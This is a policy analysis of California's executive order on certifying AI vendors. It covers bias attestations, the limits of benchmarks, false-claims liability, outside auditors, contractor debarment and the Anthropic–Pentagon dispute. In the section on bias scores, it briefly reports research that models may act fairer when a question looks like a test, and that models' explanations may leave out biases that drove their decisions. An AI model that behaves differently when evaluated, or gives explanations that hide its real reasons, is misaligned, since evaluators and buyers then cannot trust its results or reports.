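But the state introduced its GenAI disclosure rules without waiting for a bill. The California Department of General Services (DGS) carried out part of Newsom's 2023 order through a bulletin to state buyers, *Initial Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2024). It later warned technology vendors about new contract terms in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Contract Language* (2024). According to GovTech's *DGS Alerts Tech Vendors to New GenAI Rules in State Contracts*, DGS and the California Department of Technology (CDT) also invited vendors to an online forum on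 the draft. Part 1 does not require such consultation.

DGS could probably add a short AI certification in the same way if it only asked bidders for information. Formal rulemaking is slower because an agency has to publish its proposal, take comments and send the result to the state's Office of Administrative Law. In May 2026, that office was reviewing DGS's plan to extend small-business certifications from two years to three. DGS would have to use formal rulemaking if an AI certification conflicted with an existing regulation. It might also have to if the certification set a general standard for every seller, since California agencies usually cannot impose such rules on the public by bulletin.

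Only the Legislature could change a procurement statute. If a statute required a department to choose the cheapest qualified bid, DGS could not use a form to let the department reject that bid over the bidder's bias policy. Excluding companies for their conduct would also raise questions about contractor responsibility, which Part 3 covers. These limits may explain why Part 1 is so cautious, since a certification that required very little could take effect quickly but one with real standards might need a bill.

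### A small firm fills in the form

Suppose a firm with twelve employees bids $240,000 to supply a state department with a chatbot that explains the rules for unemployment benefits in English and Vietnamese. The firm wrote the chatbot's software but pays a large AI company for access to the model that produces the answers. Its bid is above $100,000, so it signs the section 2010 certification. It also discloses that it will supply GenAI. The table shows how it might complete an AI certification based on Part 1, although the state has published no such form.

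| Subject | What the firm could attest to | Evidence it could attach | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | The chatbot produces only text, accepts no uploaded images and refuses sexual requests | Settings, terms of use and a log of test requests | How the developer screened the training data |
| Harmful bias | Staff test the answers in both languages, and a named manager can switch the chatbot off | Test results and a schedule for new tests | Why the model does worse in one language |
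| Civil rights and liberties | The chatbot explains rules but decides no claims, and users can reach a person | Screenshots, a schedule for deleting chats and a policy on police requests | What the developer keeps and what its other customers do with the model |

The entry on bias would be the hardest to write. Suppose the staff ask the chatbot the same 300 questions in each language, and it gets 95% right in English but 88% in Vietnamese. Someone could lose a benefit because of a wrong answer, so the gap may well count as harmful bias. If the form has room for an explanation, the firm can report both figures and promise to have a Vietnamese speaker correct the common errors. If the form only has a box confirming that the model displays no harmful bias, the firm has to guess what the state means by "harmful bias". A cautious firm might leave the box empty and lose the contract to a competitor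 that never tested its chatbot in Vietnamese.

The firm would also have to be careful about repeating the developer's claims, because it could be liable for false ones. Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* also raises this risk. It would be safer for the firm to write that the developer says it filters its training data than to state as fact that it does.

Cleary Gottlieb advises companies to prepare by making a "privileged" inventory of their AI tools, meaning one protected by lawyer-client confidentiality. This could help a company find problems before it signs anything. But the company could also keep the inventory to itself and give the state only a brief summary.

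The developer might replace the model six months into the contract. If the state copied the timing in section 2010, the firm would not have to certify again until renewal, even though its test results described the old model.

The firm could eventually ask an outsider to check its answers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom signed laws in September 2026 setting up independent verification organizations to assess AI systems. His order later that month gave GovOps until May 1, 2027, to post the criteria for these organizations. The firm therefore could not yet get a report from a state-certified body, and a small firm might not be able to afford one later.

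### What the agencies delivered by July 28, 2026

DGS and CDT do not appear to have published their recommendations under Part 1 or announced that they submitted them. The last clear official update came at the DGS meeting on May 14. Sarah Cering, who heads the department's procurement policy branch, said DGS and CDT were developing policy updates and that recommendations were due to the governor by the end of July.

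The agencies could have met the deadline by sending their recommendations to Newsom privately. But if he had adopted a certification, state buyers would need to know about it. The California Department of General Services (DGS) announced its GenAI rules in numbered bulletins, including *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2025). By July 9, 2026, the series had reached only its second issue of the year, *Launch of Pulse digital magazine* (2026). No bulletin or contract form with an AI certification appears to have followed.

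NationGraph, which tracks public procurement, gave a different account after the deadline. Its article says that CDT and DGS had set certification standards, that vendors who fail them will be ineligible for California contracts, and that a public registry of certified vendors is planned. The article cites no state document for these claims. The order does not mention a registry, though one of the laws Newsom signed in September creates one for AI auditors.

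The article's main evidence is that public bodies in California issued nine AI-related requests for proposals in the 30 days to August 27, about three times the monthly average. It infers that agencies had been waiting for the new rules. But its examples are the housing authority in the city of Alameda, the Los Angeles building department, a county sanitation agency and the San Diego police, and the order covers none of them. The article also reports 17 requests in July 2025, before the order existed, so nine in a month could easily be normal variation.

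Newsom has not mentioned any results either. In his September order, he listed what agencies had produced under the 2023 order, including procurement guidelines, reports and pilot projects, but he only restated the aim of N-5-26. His office has publicized other recommendations quickly. Those he requested in September, on safety laws for AI developers, were due on November 16, and his office released *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) two days later.

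The first bulletin for buyers under the 2023 order came out about six and a half months after the order. At that pace, a certification under N-5-26 would have appeared in mid-October 2026. But in 2023 the agencies could issue guidelines without the governor adopting them first. If Newsom does not decide on the certifications before he leaves office, the decision will fall to Becerra.

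## Would a company's certification show that its AI is safe to use?

A certification would not by itself show that a company's AI is safe to use. In it, the company could describe how it tests its product and what it does to prevent misuse. But the company would sign it before a department had set the product up, and much of the risk depends on how the department does that. The certification would still have some value, because a company that lied in it could owe the state money.

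### What a company can't know before the sale

A department that buys a benefits chatbot decides which documents the chatbot draws on, which languages it offers and whether staff read its answers. The department might later use the same model to sort applications. The company can describe its tests, but they can't cover choices the department hasn't made yet.

Kim, the former DGS director who complained about slow approvals, objects to certifications because bias usually appears only in particular applications and data sets, under conditions that nobody fully anticipated. A company that certifies the absence of bias is therefore guaranteeing how its tool will behave after someone else configures it. He compares this to asking a carmaker to promise that drivers won't crash.

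The comparison is a little unfair, because American carmakers do certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, such as those for brakes. That certification isn't understood as a promise about how people will drive. Carmakers can make it because the standards specify what a car has to achieve, whereas Part 1 sets no standard for harmful bias.

Kim's objection is decisive against a form that only has a box confirming that there is no harmful bias. It matters less if the form has room for an explanation, because a company can truthfully describe its safeguards before a sale. Kim thinks certifications are useful for setting expectations. The danger is that a buyer will mistake a good description for proof that the product treats people fairly.

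### Bias scores depend on the test

Researchers often measure bias in language models, the systems behind chatbots, by scoring their answers to a fixed set of questions called a benchmark. A company filling in a certification would probably cite these scores.

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, examined how much the scores depend on details that shouldn't matter. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions from two bias benchmarks in 22 formats, and ran each format five times. The formats varied in how they presented the answer choices (11 ways, including letters, numbers and bullets) and in whether they asked for the answer before or after the reasoning.

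On the first benchmark, BBQ, the format typically explained 55% to 61% of the variation in a model's score for one kind of bias, such as age or religion. On the second, it explained 85% to 90%. With 22 formats and five runs each, chance alone would produce a figure of about 19%. These figures compare the effect of the format with random variation between runs, so they don't mean that the format matters more than the choice of model. But in the categories that the study charts, changing the format could move a model from one end of the ranking to the other.

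BBQ scores run from −1 to 1, and zero is the fairest. On questions about physical appearance, the model GLM 4.7 Flash scored 0.122 in one format and −0.002 in another. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 57-fold difference, but that ratio makes the gap seem larger than it is because the smaller number is almost zero. Still, a company could try both formats, report only the second and truthfully state that its model showed almost no bias.

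The results in *BiAxisBias* (2026) are milder. It gave eight models the same statements in five equivalent wordings, and the model's choice changed at least once in 17.1% of cases. Some of that was randomness, since repeating a single wording three times changed the choice in 6.3% of cases, compared with an average of 10.5% for three different wordings. Each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly stable. A benchmark may therefore be good enough to identify a clearly better model, but it is much less suited to certifying that a model stays under a fixed limit.

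A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) studied which pronouns six openly available models chose for people with traits such as a moustache or long hair. Mentioning gender, or phrasing the prompt as an instruction, changed the pronoun in roughly half of cases for most of the models. The models tended to move from "he" towards "they". If this happens more widely, a model could look fairer in a bias test than it is in actual use. But these models were fairly small, and choosing a pronoun is very different from deciding a benefits claim.

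The direction of bias can change with the task or the model. In a hiring task, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that five of seven models favored women. In a loan task, some models favored applicants proficient in English. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and found that racial bias reversed direction between model generations. A company that certified last year's model could be wrong about which group this year's model disadvantages.

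Bias may still be measurable. Tang and colleagues got more consistent results by watching models talk to each other. For example, they told one model that it was a Black physician and measured how readily it gave up its answer when the other model disagreed. Across 8 million conversations, each model showed its own pattern, which tended to recur across benchmarks. This lends some support to Kim's view that the state should test products in conditions close to real use.

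### One product, two sets of applicants

Suppose a company sells software that checks whether applications for a benefit are complete. The software sometimes flags a complete application as incomplete, which delays the applicant's money. This happens to 5% of applicants who send documents in English and 25% of those who send them in Vietnamese.

The company tests for bias on complete applications from 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Vietnamese speakers across the country. It counts a gap of less than five percentage points between the two groups as a pass. Most of the Vietnamese speakers in the sample have lived in the United States for years and send documents in English. The department that buys the software serves many recent arrivals, who don't send their documents in English.

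| | Company's test | Department's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese speakers who send documents in Vietnamese | 100 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Vietnamese speakers flagged by mistake | 70 (7%) | 170 (17%) |
| English speakers flagged by mistake | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Gap | 2 points | 12 points |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

In the company's test, the software wrongly flags 45 of the 900 Vietnamese speakers with English documents and 25 of the 100 with Vietnamese documents. In the department, the same software wrongly flags 20 of 400 and 150 of 600, respectively. The company could truthfully certify that the software passed its test. The company would have found the problem only by reporting errors separately for each document language, which it had no particular reason to do.

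### Testing, audits and logs

Kim would rely mainly on user acceptance testing, which the state already uses for large IT projects. The department and the company would run the tool together on representative data, in a controlled environment that mirrors how it will operate. They would write measurable baselines into the contract. For the benefits software, the baseline could be a gap of less than five points among the department's own applicants.

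Such a test would need enough cases to make a difference between the groups clear. With 100 complete applications from each group, the department could expect about 17 mistaken flags for Vietnamese speakers and 5 for English speakers, a difference that would be hard to miss. With 20 from each, it could expect three or four for Vietnamese speakers and one for English speakers, and staff might easily attribute the difference to chance.

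The source of the test data is less clear. Real applications contain personal information, but the state's rules for early GenAI trials allow only public data. The department would need an exception, records with identities removed, or made-up applicants. Kim suggests using AI to generate test personas and unusual cases, which analysts would refine and approve. That would be cheap, but the test would cover only problems someone had thought of, so the software would pass again if nobody included a Vietnamese birth certificate.

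Kim proposes an optional independent adviser for departments that don't have the staff to run these tests. The role is modelled on the criteria architect in state construction, who helps a public agency specify a building that others will design and build.

Kim also wants regular audits after a system goes live, which he correctly says the order doesn't address. Under the state's GenAI rules, contract managers are already supposed to keep checking for errors and bias, but Kim's proposal is more specific. Under his proposal, a department might audit a risk-scoring tool every quarter against a fresh sample of cases, because policies, populations and data all change. The reversal in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests doing the same whenever the developer replaces the model. However, departments can audit only the systems they know about, and the state's first inventory missed several.

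His last proposal is for logs that show how a tool reached a decision, including which inputs mattered and what would have changed the result. Staff would review them after a complaint or an odd statistic, or during regular sampling or an audit. Kim thinks AI could be better than people at leaving such a record. *Biases in the Blind Spot* gives a reason to doubt this, since it looked specifically for biases that models did not mention when they explained their decisions. A log of a model's stated reasons could look fair even if the decision was biased. Keeping the full input and output would be more useful, because a reviewer could rerun the case with only the name or language changed. But that would mean storing more personal data, and the order calls for data minimization.

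Kim expects companies to resist some of this. He argues that the business rules, prompts and configuration of a state system belong to the state, or that the state should at least have access to them.

### What a false certification could cost

The best argument for certifications is that a company could be liable for false statements in them. Pillsbury expects this risk to keep companies vigilant, but suing under the California False Claims Act is not simple.

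The act, which begins at Government Code section 12650, covers companies that knowingly submit a false claim for payment to the state or make a false statement that is material to such a claim. A company that breaks it can owe three times the state's losses, plus a penalty for each violation. The Attorney General can sue. A private person, such as an employee who saw the real test results, can also sue and receive a share of the money recovered.

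The certification would not normally be the claim. A company would sign it with the bid, win the contract and later send invoices. The state would argue that the invoices were false claims because the company had won the work with a false statement. It would have to prove three main things:

- The statement was false.
- The company knew this, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest mistake is not enough.
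- The statement was material, meaning that it could naturally influence the state's decision to pay.

To recover three times its losses, the state would also have to show what it had lost.

If a company certifies that it tests every new version in Vietnamese but has never done so, it is knowingly making a false statement. The statement is probably also material if the invitation to bid required such testing. A company that avoided running tests so that it could sign a "no known bias" statement would also risk liability, because deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. The act also covers a company that benefits from a false claim submitted by accident, discovers the error and doesn't tell the state within a reasonable time.

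Suppose the company certifies that it "takes reasonable steps to reduce harmful bias". Almost any step would make that true. The company could also say that it honestly understood "harmful" to mean something narrower than the state did. If the state had never set a limit on bias, it would struggle to show that a particular level would have affected payment. And if the department learned of the problem and kept paying, the company could use that as evidence that the statement didn't matter.

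A 2020 review of commercial hiring software, described in *Invisible Filters* (2025), found that vendors often failed to support their claims about reducing bias and defined bias vaguely or inconsistently.

The act would not help the Vietnamese speakers in the example above, because the company's statement about its own test was true. A baseline in the contract would help them more. If the software exceeded the agreed gap, the department could demand a fix or claim breach of contract without proving that anyone had lied.

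A competitor could also challenge a certification through a bid protest, a formal objection to the award of a contract. Pillsbury mentions protests only for Part 3, where an agency fails to exclude a company that should be ineligible, but a protest could also work against a certification that the invitation to bid made mandatory. The competitor would have to show that the department broke its own bidding rules or that the competitor should have won, depending on the type of purchase.

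A competitor could easily prove that the winner's form was blank or missing, but proving that an answer was false would be much harder, because the competitor would usually have only days to file and no access to the winner's test results. Vague wording in the invitation would also make a challenge harder. If the invitation only asks bidders to explain their safeguards, almost any explanation will satisfy it.

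The closing clause of N-5-26 prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the state, but it would not block either route because both are based on other laws.

### Outside auditors

Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, that could eventually give buyers better evidence than a company's own claims. Senate Bill 813 sets up independent verification organizations, and Assembly Bill 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally. Both use a broad definition of AI that would cover a benefits chatbot or fraud-scoring software as well as the most powerful models.

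An independent verification organization is an auditor that GovOps has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show competence and submit the methods they plan to use. GovOps must consider whether applicants can assess a system in operation, which addresses Kim's concern more closely than testing a model before sale. The company under assessment may pay the organization at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill called these organizations "effectively super-auditors".

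AB 1405 requires less of an auditor who wants to register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants supply a description of their services, any accreditations and a standard procedure, and the state must make clear that registration is not an endorsement. The rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors may not review their own work or look for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, including important gaps in the evidence. A department could learn a lot from that part of a report, which might reveal that the auditor had tested only in English.

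SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an auditor, although StateScoop refers to "California's new audit requirements". A department could presumably still make an audit a condition of a contract if procurement law allowed it. AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes an audit of compliance with discrimination law, but it is less clear whether it includes an audit of a voluntary certification.

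Even a good audit wouldn't decide a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, because SB 813 treats the fact that an audit took place as relevant but not conclusive. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory AI audits.

Neither system is running yet. SB 813 gave GovOps until January 1, 2028, to write its criteria, and AB 1405 gave it until January 1, 2029, to open the registry. Executive Order N-9-26, signed nine days after the two laws, moved these deadlines up to May 1 and December 1, 2027. The May deadline is for publishing the criteria and application requirements, so the first designations could come later. The order doesn't change the January 2029 start of AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors, who could therefore keep selling the same audits for about 13 months after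 the public registry opens.

### Rules for the largest developers

California's other safety measures mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Senate Bill 53 already requires the largest of them to publish safety frameworks. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) says a framework covers how the company governs itself, follows recognized standards, and identifies and reduces major risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and creates a civil penalty that the Attorney General can enforce, according to the Governor of California (2025).

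GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies powers to check what they say. Part 1 of N-5-26 also relies on companies in this way, but it doesn't include the powers to check their claims.

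A department would learn little from SB 53 documents about how a chatbot treats Vietnamese speakers, but another disclosure law may help. The California Legislature's *SB 53* notes that developers of generative AI already have to post documentation about their training data, and this duty is not limited to the largest companies. A buyer could at least check whether that documentation mentions Vietnamese.

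N-9-26 also asked GovOps to study tougher rules for frontier developers, including placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs, having outsiders verify their safety reports and requiring a "kill switch" for their models. These measures would do little for an ordinary purchase unless the state was buying directly from one of those developers. Even then, they would concern the model more than the department's use of it.

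The recommendations released on November 18 go further in one respect. According to the Governor's summary, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

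The phrase "all AI companies" could include a small firm that builds a benefits chatbot on someone else's model. If so, the firm would need an independent test to do business, and a state buyer could ask for the results. But the summary doesn't define the phrase, and the dangers it describes come from very powerful models. The Legislature would have to decide which companies the standards cover. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

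## Which companies could be barred from state contracts?

Part 3 has not barred any company so far. It only required GovOps to recommend how the state could judge companies by their record in court rather than by what they certify about themselves. If the state adopted Part 3's wording literally, few large technology companies would lose state business, because they usually settle privacy and discrimination cases before a court decides whether they broke the law.

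### How California excludes bidders now

State buyers have to decide whether a bid meets their requirements and whether the bidder is "responsible". The California Department of General Services' *Determining Responsive Bid and Responsible Bidder*, a page of the state's contracting manual, defines a responsible bidder as one with the experience, facilities, reputation and money to perform the contract. For public works, such as roads and buildings, California's *Public Contract Code section 1103* also requires trustworthiness.

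Neither definition mentions privacy or civil liberties. A buyer could still argue that a company that lost a privacy case has a bad reputation or can't be trusted. That would be a good argument if the company was bidding to store medical records, but a poor one if it was selling laptops.

The leading case is *City of Inglewood-L.A. County Civic Center Auth. v. Superior Court* (1972), which the California Supreme Court decided 4–3. A public authority had passed over Argo Construction, the lowest bidder for a civic center, in favor of Swinerton. The court said "responsible" covers a bidder's quality, fitness and capacity to do the work as well as its trustworthiness. But an agency can't reject a responsible low bidder just because it thinks a competitor is better. Before finding the low bidder not responsible, the agency must disclose the evidence against the bidder and let the bidder respond,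 but it doesn't have to hold anything like a trial.

An agency can't avoid this step by citing a fault in the paperwork. In *Great West Contractors, Inc. v. Irvine Unified School District*, the California Court of Appeal warned against calling a bid "nonresponsive" when the real objection is to the bidder. So a department couldn't use a minor fault in a mandatory AI certification as an excuse to exclude a company whose conduct it disliked. Both cases concerned local construction projects, so it is less clear exactly what procedure the state owes a software company.

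Debarment is more serious than losing one contract because it shuts a company out of future ones. In *Golden Day Schools, Inc. v. State Dept. of Education* (2000), the California Court of Appeal reviewed the state's three-year debarment of a child care contractor. The court held that the contractor had a right to a hearing before an impartial decision-maker, and the hearing the state had given it did not have one.

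The grounds for excluding companies are scattered across state law, and most are narrow:

- **Crime.** Under the California Legislature's *Public Contract Code section 10285.1*, an agency may suspend a bidder for up to three years after a conviction for fraud, bribery, collusion or a similar offense connected with a public works contract. The California Legislature's *Public Contract Code section 10285.2* requires a hearing first, at which the agency must consider whether the bidder cooperated with the authorities and agreed to repay the damage.
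- **Poor performance.** DGS may remove a bidder that proved unreliable on earlier state contracts, under the California Legislature's *Public Contract Code section 10303*.
- **Earlier disqualification.** The California Legislature's *Public Contract Code section 10162* makes certain bidders disclose whether they have ever lost the right to work on a government project because of a violation of law or a safety regulation. The state may reject a bid on that basis.
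- **Abuse of preference programs.** A company that cheats the programs for small businesses and disabled veterans faces a suspension of three to ten years for a first violation, according to the California Department of General Services' *SB DVBE Program Violations and Sanctions*.

California also bars companies over investments in Iran. Under the California Department of General Services' *Iran Contracting Act* rules, a company on the department's list can't bid for or renew a state contract worth $1 million or more. Bidders certify that they are not on the list, and buyers have to check. The department compiles the list from credible public information, as the California Globe explains, and no court is involved.

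The first list had 65 companies, according to the California Department of General Services' *Iran Contracting Report* (2011). By August 2020, the department's *Entities Prohibited from Contracting with Public Entities in California* (2020) named only ten, mostly oil companies such as Sinopec and Petróleos de Venezuela. Few of them were likely to bid for state contracts, so the ban probably caused the state little difficulty. A ban on a major software supplier would cause much more.

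Cities have also excluded companies based on their own findings. San Diego permanently debarred a construction firm after its city council found corrupt practices, according to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Southern California Underground Contractors, Inc. v. City of San Diego* (2003). The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Public Integrity Review* (2020) reports that the city was then seeking to debar a contractor whose chief executive faced a criminal complaint. Part 3 would require firmer proof than either city or the Iran list.

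### What "judicially determined" would cover

The order doesn't define "judicially determined". The table gives the most natural reading for six ways in which a dispute could end or pause.

| Outcome | Would it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgment after a trial, with no appeal left | Yes | A court has found that the company broke the law |
| Jury verdict on appeal | Unclear | A higher court could still reverse it |
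| Preliminary injunction | Probably not | The judge has only assessed who is likely to win |
| Settlement without admission | No | Nobody has decided whether the company broke the law |
| Regulator's fine | No, unless a court upholds the finding | A regulator is not a court |
| Private arbitration award | Probably not | An arbitrator is not a judge, even if a court later enforces the award |

GovOps could model tighter wording on several existing laws. The strictest is California's *Public Contract Code section 10296*, which concerns companies that defy federal court orders to comply with the National Labor Relations Board. A contractor must swear that federal courts have made no more than one "final, unappealable" contempt finding against it over such orders in the past two years. If GovOps copied this wording, a verdict still under appeal would not count.

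The California Legislature's *Public Contract Code section 10490* is closer to what Newsom asked for. It bars companies that have violated a federal rule on disclosing their use of minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbors. A "final judgment or settlement" in a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can establish the violation. The ban covers information technology contracts, but only those related to the products that made the company subject to the rule. It ends after three years, or sooner if the company corrects the violation.

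For construction contractors, the Legislature went further and included regulators' penalties. A decision from the California Courts quotes a Labor Code section that bars contractors from registering for public works if they have overdue penalties from a court or any "federal, state, or local administrative agency". Lawmakers evidently name settlements and agency orders when they want to include them. Newsom mentioned neither, which is a good reason to think Part 3 leaves them out.

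A literal reading of Part 3 would leave out much of California's own privacy enforcement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board decisions* page lists orders issued by the agency's board, not a court. In one case, a Virginia data broker agreed to pay $36,400 to resolve claims that it had registered late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. Late registration is hardly a reason to ban a company from state work, but the same reading would leave out a much larger fine for selling people's medical data. A company that paid such a fine would stay eligible, while one that challenged it in court and lost might not.

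Preliminary injunctions are a weak basis for a ban because they come before a full trial. In *Stacy & Witbeck, Inc. v. City and County of San Francisco* (1995), for example, San Francisco had declared a contractor irresponsible for knowingly filing a false claim, and a trial court issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the city from enforcing that finding. The California Court of Appeal reversed the injunction. The case also suggests that a company that lied in an AI certification could lose future contracts as well as owe money.

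"Unlawfully undermined" is harder to apply than "judicially determined". Courts decide whether a company violated a particular law, not whether it "undermined" civil liberties, so an official would have to decide which judgments fit. Suppose an employee wins a discrimination suit against a software company with 50,000 employees. A court has determined that the company discriminated unlawfully, and Part 3 doesn't require the violation to be widespread, recent or connected with the company's products. If an official counted that judgment, the test could cover a large employer because of one manager's conduct, yet miss a company whose whole business relies on questionable surveillance.

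### Google, Clearview and Meta

Three well-known cases show how much depends on the way a dispute ends.

In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that **Google** had invaded the privacy of millions of people by collecting data about their app use after they had turned off a tracking setting. The jury awarded about $425 million, and Google said it would appeal. Part 3 seems to describe this kind of finding. Whether the finding would count during an appeal depends on the wording, and it would not count under the "final, unappealable" standard. If it did count, departments that use Google's software might have to replace it because of a dispute over consumer apps.

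**Clearview AI** built a face recognition database from photos it collected online. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it in Illinois in 2020 for taking people's faceprints without their consent. In 2022 Clearview settled without admitting liability and agreed to stop offering the database to most private companies in the United States. A judge had earlier refused to dismiss the case, but that ruling only allowed the claims to proceed. Clearview would therefore pass the test, even though face recognition is probably one of the first things people associate with the word "surveillance" in Part 3.

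The US Justice Department accused **Meta** in 2022 of using algorithms that discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics when deciding which Facebook users saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed, in a settlement approved by a judge, to pay a penalty of $115,054 and change its system under court supervision. No judge or jury found that Meta had discriminated, though a buyer might mistake the court order for such a finding and assume that Meta was ineligible.

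Part 3 would therefore apply to at most one of the three companies. Copying the words "final judgment or settlement" might not extend it to the other two, because section 10490 still refers to a company that "has been found to be in violation". A company that settled without admitting wrongdoing could argue that nobody had found a violation. GovOps would need to write a rule that clearly covered such settlements.

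### Is a court finding the right test?

The best reason to require a court finding is that it makes political blacklisting harder. A governor who disliked a company's views, or its donations to an opponent, couldn't exclude the company without a judgment against it. That protection matters here because Newsom signed the order weeks after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Requiring a court finding also means purchasing staff don't have to decide whether a company broke privacy law, which they lack the training and evidence to do.

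But a company that expected to lose a state contract after a bad verdict would have a strong reason to settle and insist on a clause denying liability. Large companies can afford to settle more easily than small ones. Many technology companies also require customers to take disputes to private arbitration, which keeps complaints away from judges. The state could exclude a small firm that lost at trial while buying from a large one that settled a worse case.

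Barring companies over every settlement would punish some that settled weak claims because a trial would have cost more. A better rule might have a final judgment trigger a hearing, like the one for bidders with criminal convictions, instead of an automatic ban. The agency could then ask whether the company had fixed the problem and whether the problem mattered for the contract. Serious settlements and regulators' orders could also lead to a hearing, as long as the company could contest the underlying facts.

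The rule would also need to deal with resellers. If a court ruled against a software developer, the state might still buy the same software from a reseller with no ruling against it. The law on criminal convictions avoids part of this problem by letting agencies suspend subcontractors "at any tier". Part 3 refers only to "entities" and doesn't mention subcontractors, parent companies or subsidiaries. It also doesn't specify how long a ban should last.

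Cleary Gottlieb raises a different concern, that GovOps might find that a company broke discrimination rules through conduct the federal government considers lawful. The wording of Part 3 reduces this risk because a court would have to make the finding, and GovOps would only recommend the consequences.

### Would it take a new law?

DGS could, on its own, add a sentence to its manual advising buyers that a court judgment over the misuse of personal data is relevant to a bidder's reputation. Buyers would still have to decide case by case, and their decisions would be easier to defend if the judgment related to the work. If DGS turned that advice into a rule for all bidders, it would probably have to go through formal rulemaking.

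A fixed ban would almost certainly need a statute. The Legislature created the bans over Iran and Congolese minerals, and for the minerals ban it told DGS to write the procedures. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for reforms to "suspension and ineligibility authorities", but an agency can't give itself new legal authority by editing a manual. The bid protests that Pillsbury expects over Part 3 couldn't succeed until a law or regulation made companies ineligible for these reasons.

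### What happened to the recommendations

GovOps does not appear to have published its Part 3 recommendations, which were due on July 28, 2026, though it may have sent them to Newsom privately. Neither Newsom's September order nor the governor's summary of the November report on AI safety mentions contractor responsibility.

No bill or regulation based on Part 3 appears to have followed either. A bill was unlikely in 2026 because the deadline for introducing bills had passed in February, before Newsom signed the order, and the Legislature finished its session on August 31, about five weeks after the recommendations were due. Lawmakers would have had to add the changes to an existing bill at the last minute. On September 30, the last day for signing bills, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) led with protections for workers. The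 new Legislature meets on December 7, 2026, so any bill to carry out Part 3 would probably reach Becerra rather than Newsom.

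## Why does the order have California review federal supply-chain risk labels?

Newsom probably included Part 2 so that California could keep buying from technology companies that the Trump administration blacklists. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk less than four weeks before he signed the order. The order does not name Anthropic, but Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) notes that many people read Part 2 as a response to that dispute. California also has an economic interest in the matter, since the order says that 33 of the top 50 AI companies are based in the state. But a federal designation doesn't apply to California's own purchases, so Part 2 mostly reassures state buyers that they can buy from designated companies, which they could already do.

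### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The relationship was good at first, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets on its own.

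In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

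Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day.

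Anthropic restricted Claude's use in autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill people. It also restricted surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a promise to follow the law would not protect Americans enough. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

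The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. A spokesman denied that the Pentagon wanted to conduct mass surveillance or use weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to Anthropic's rules. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

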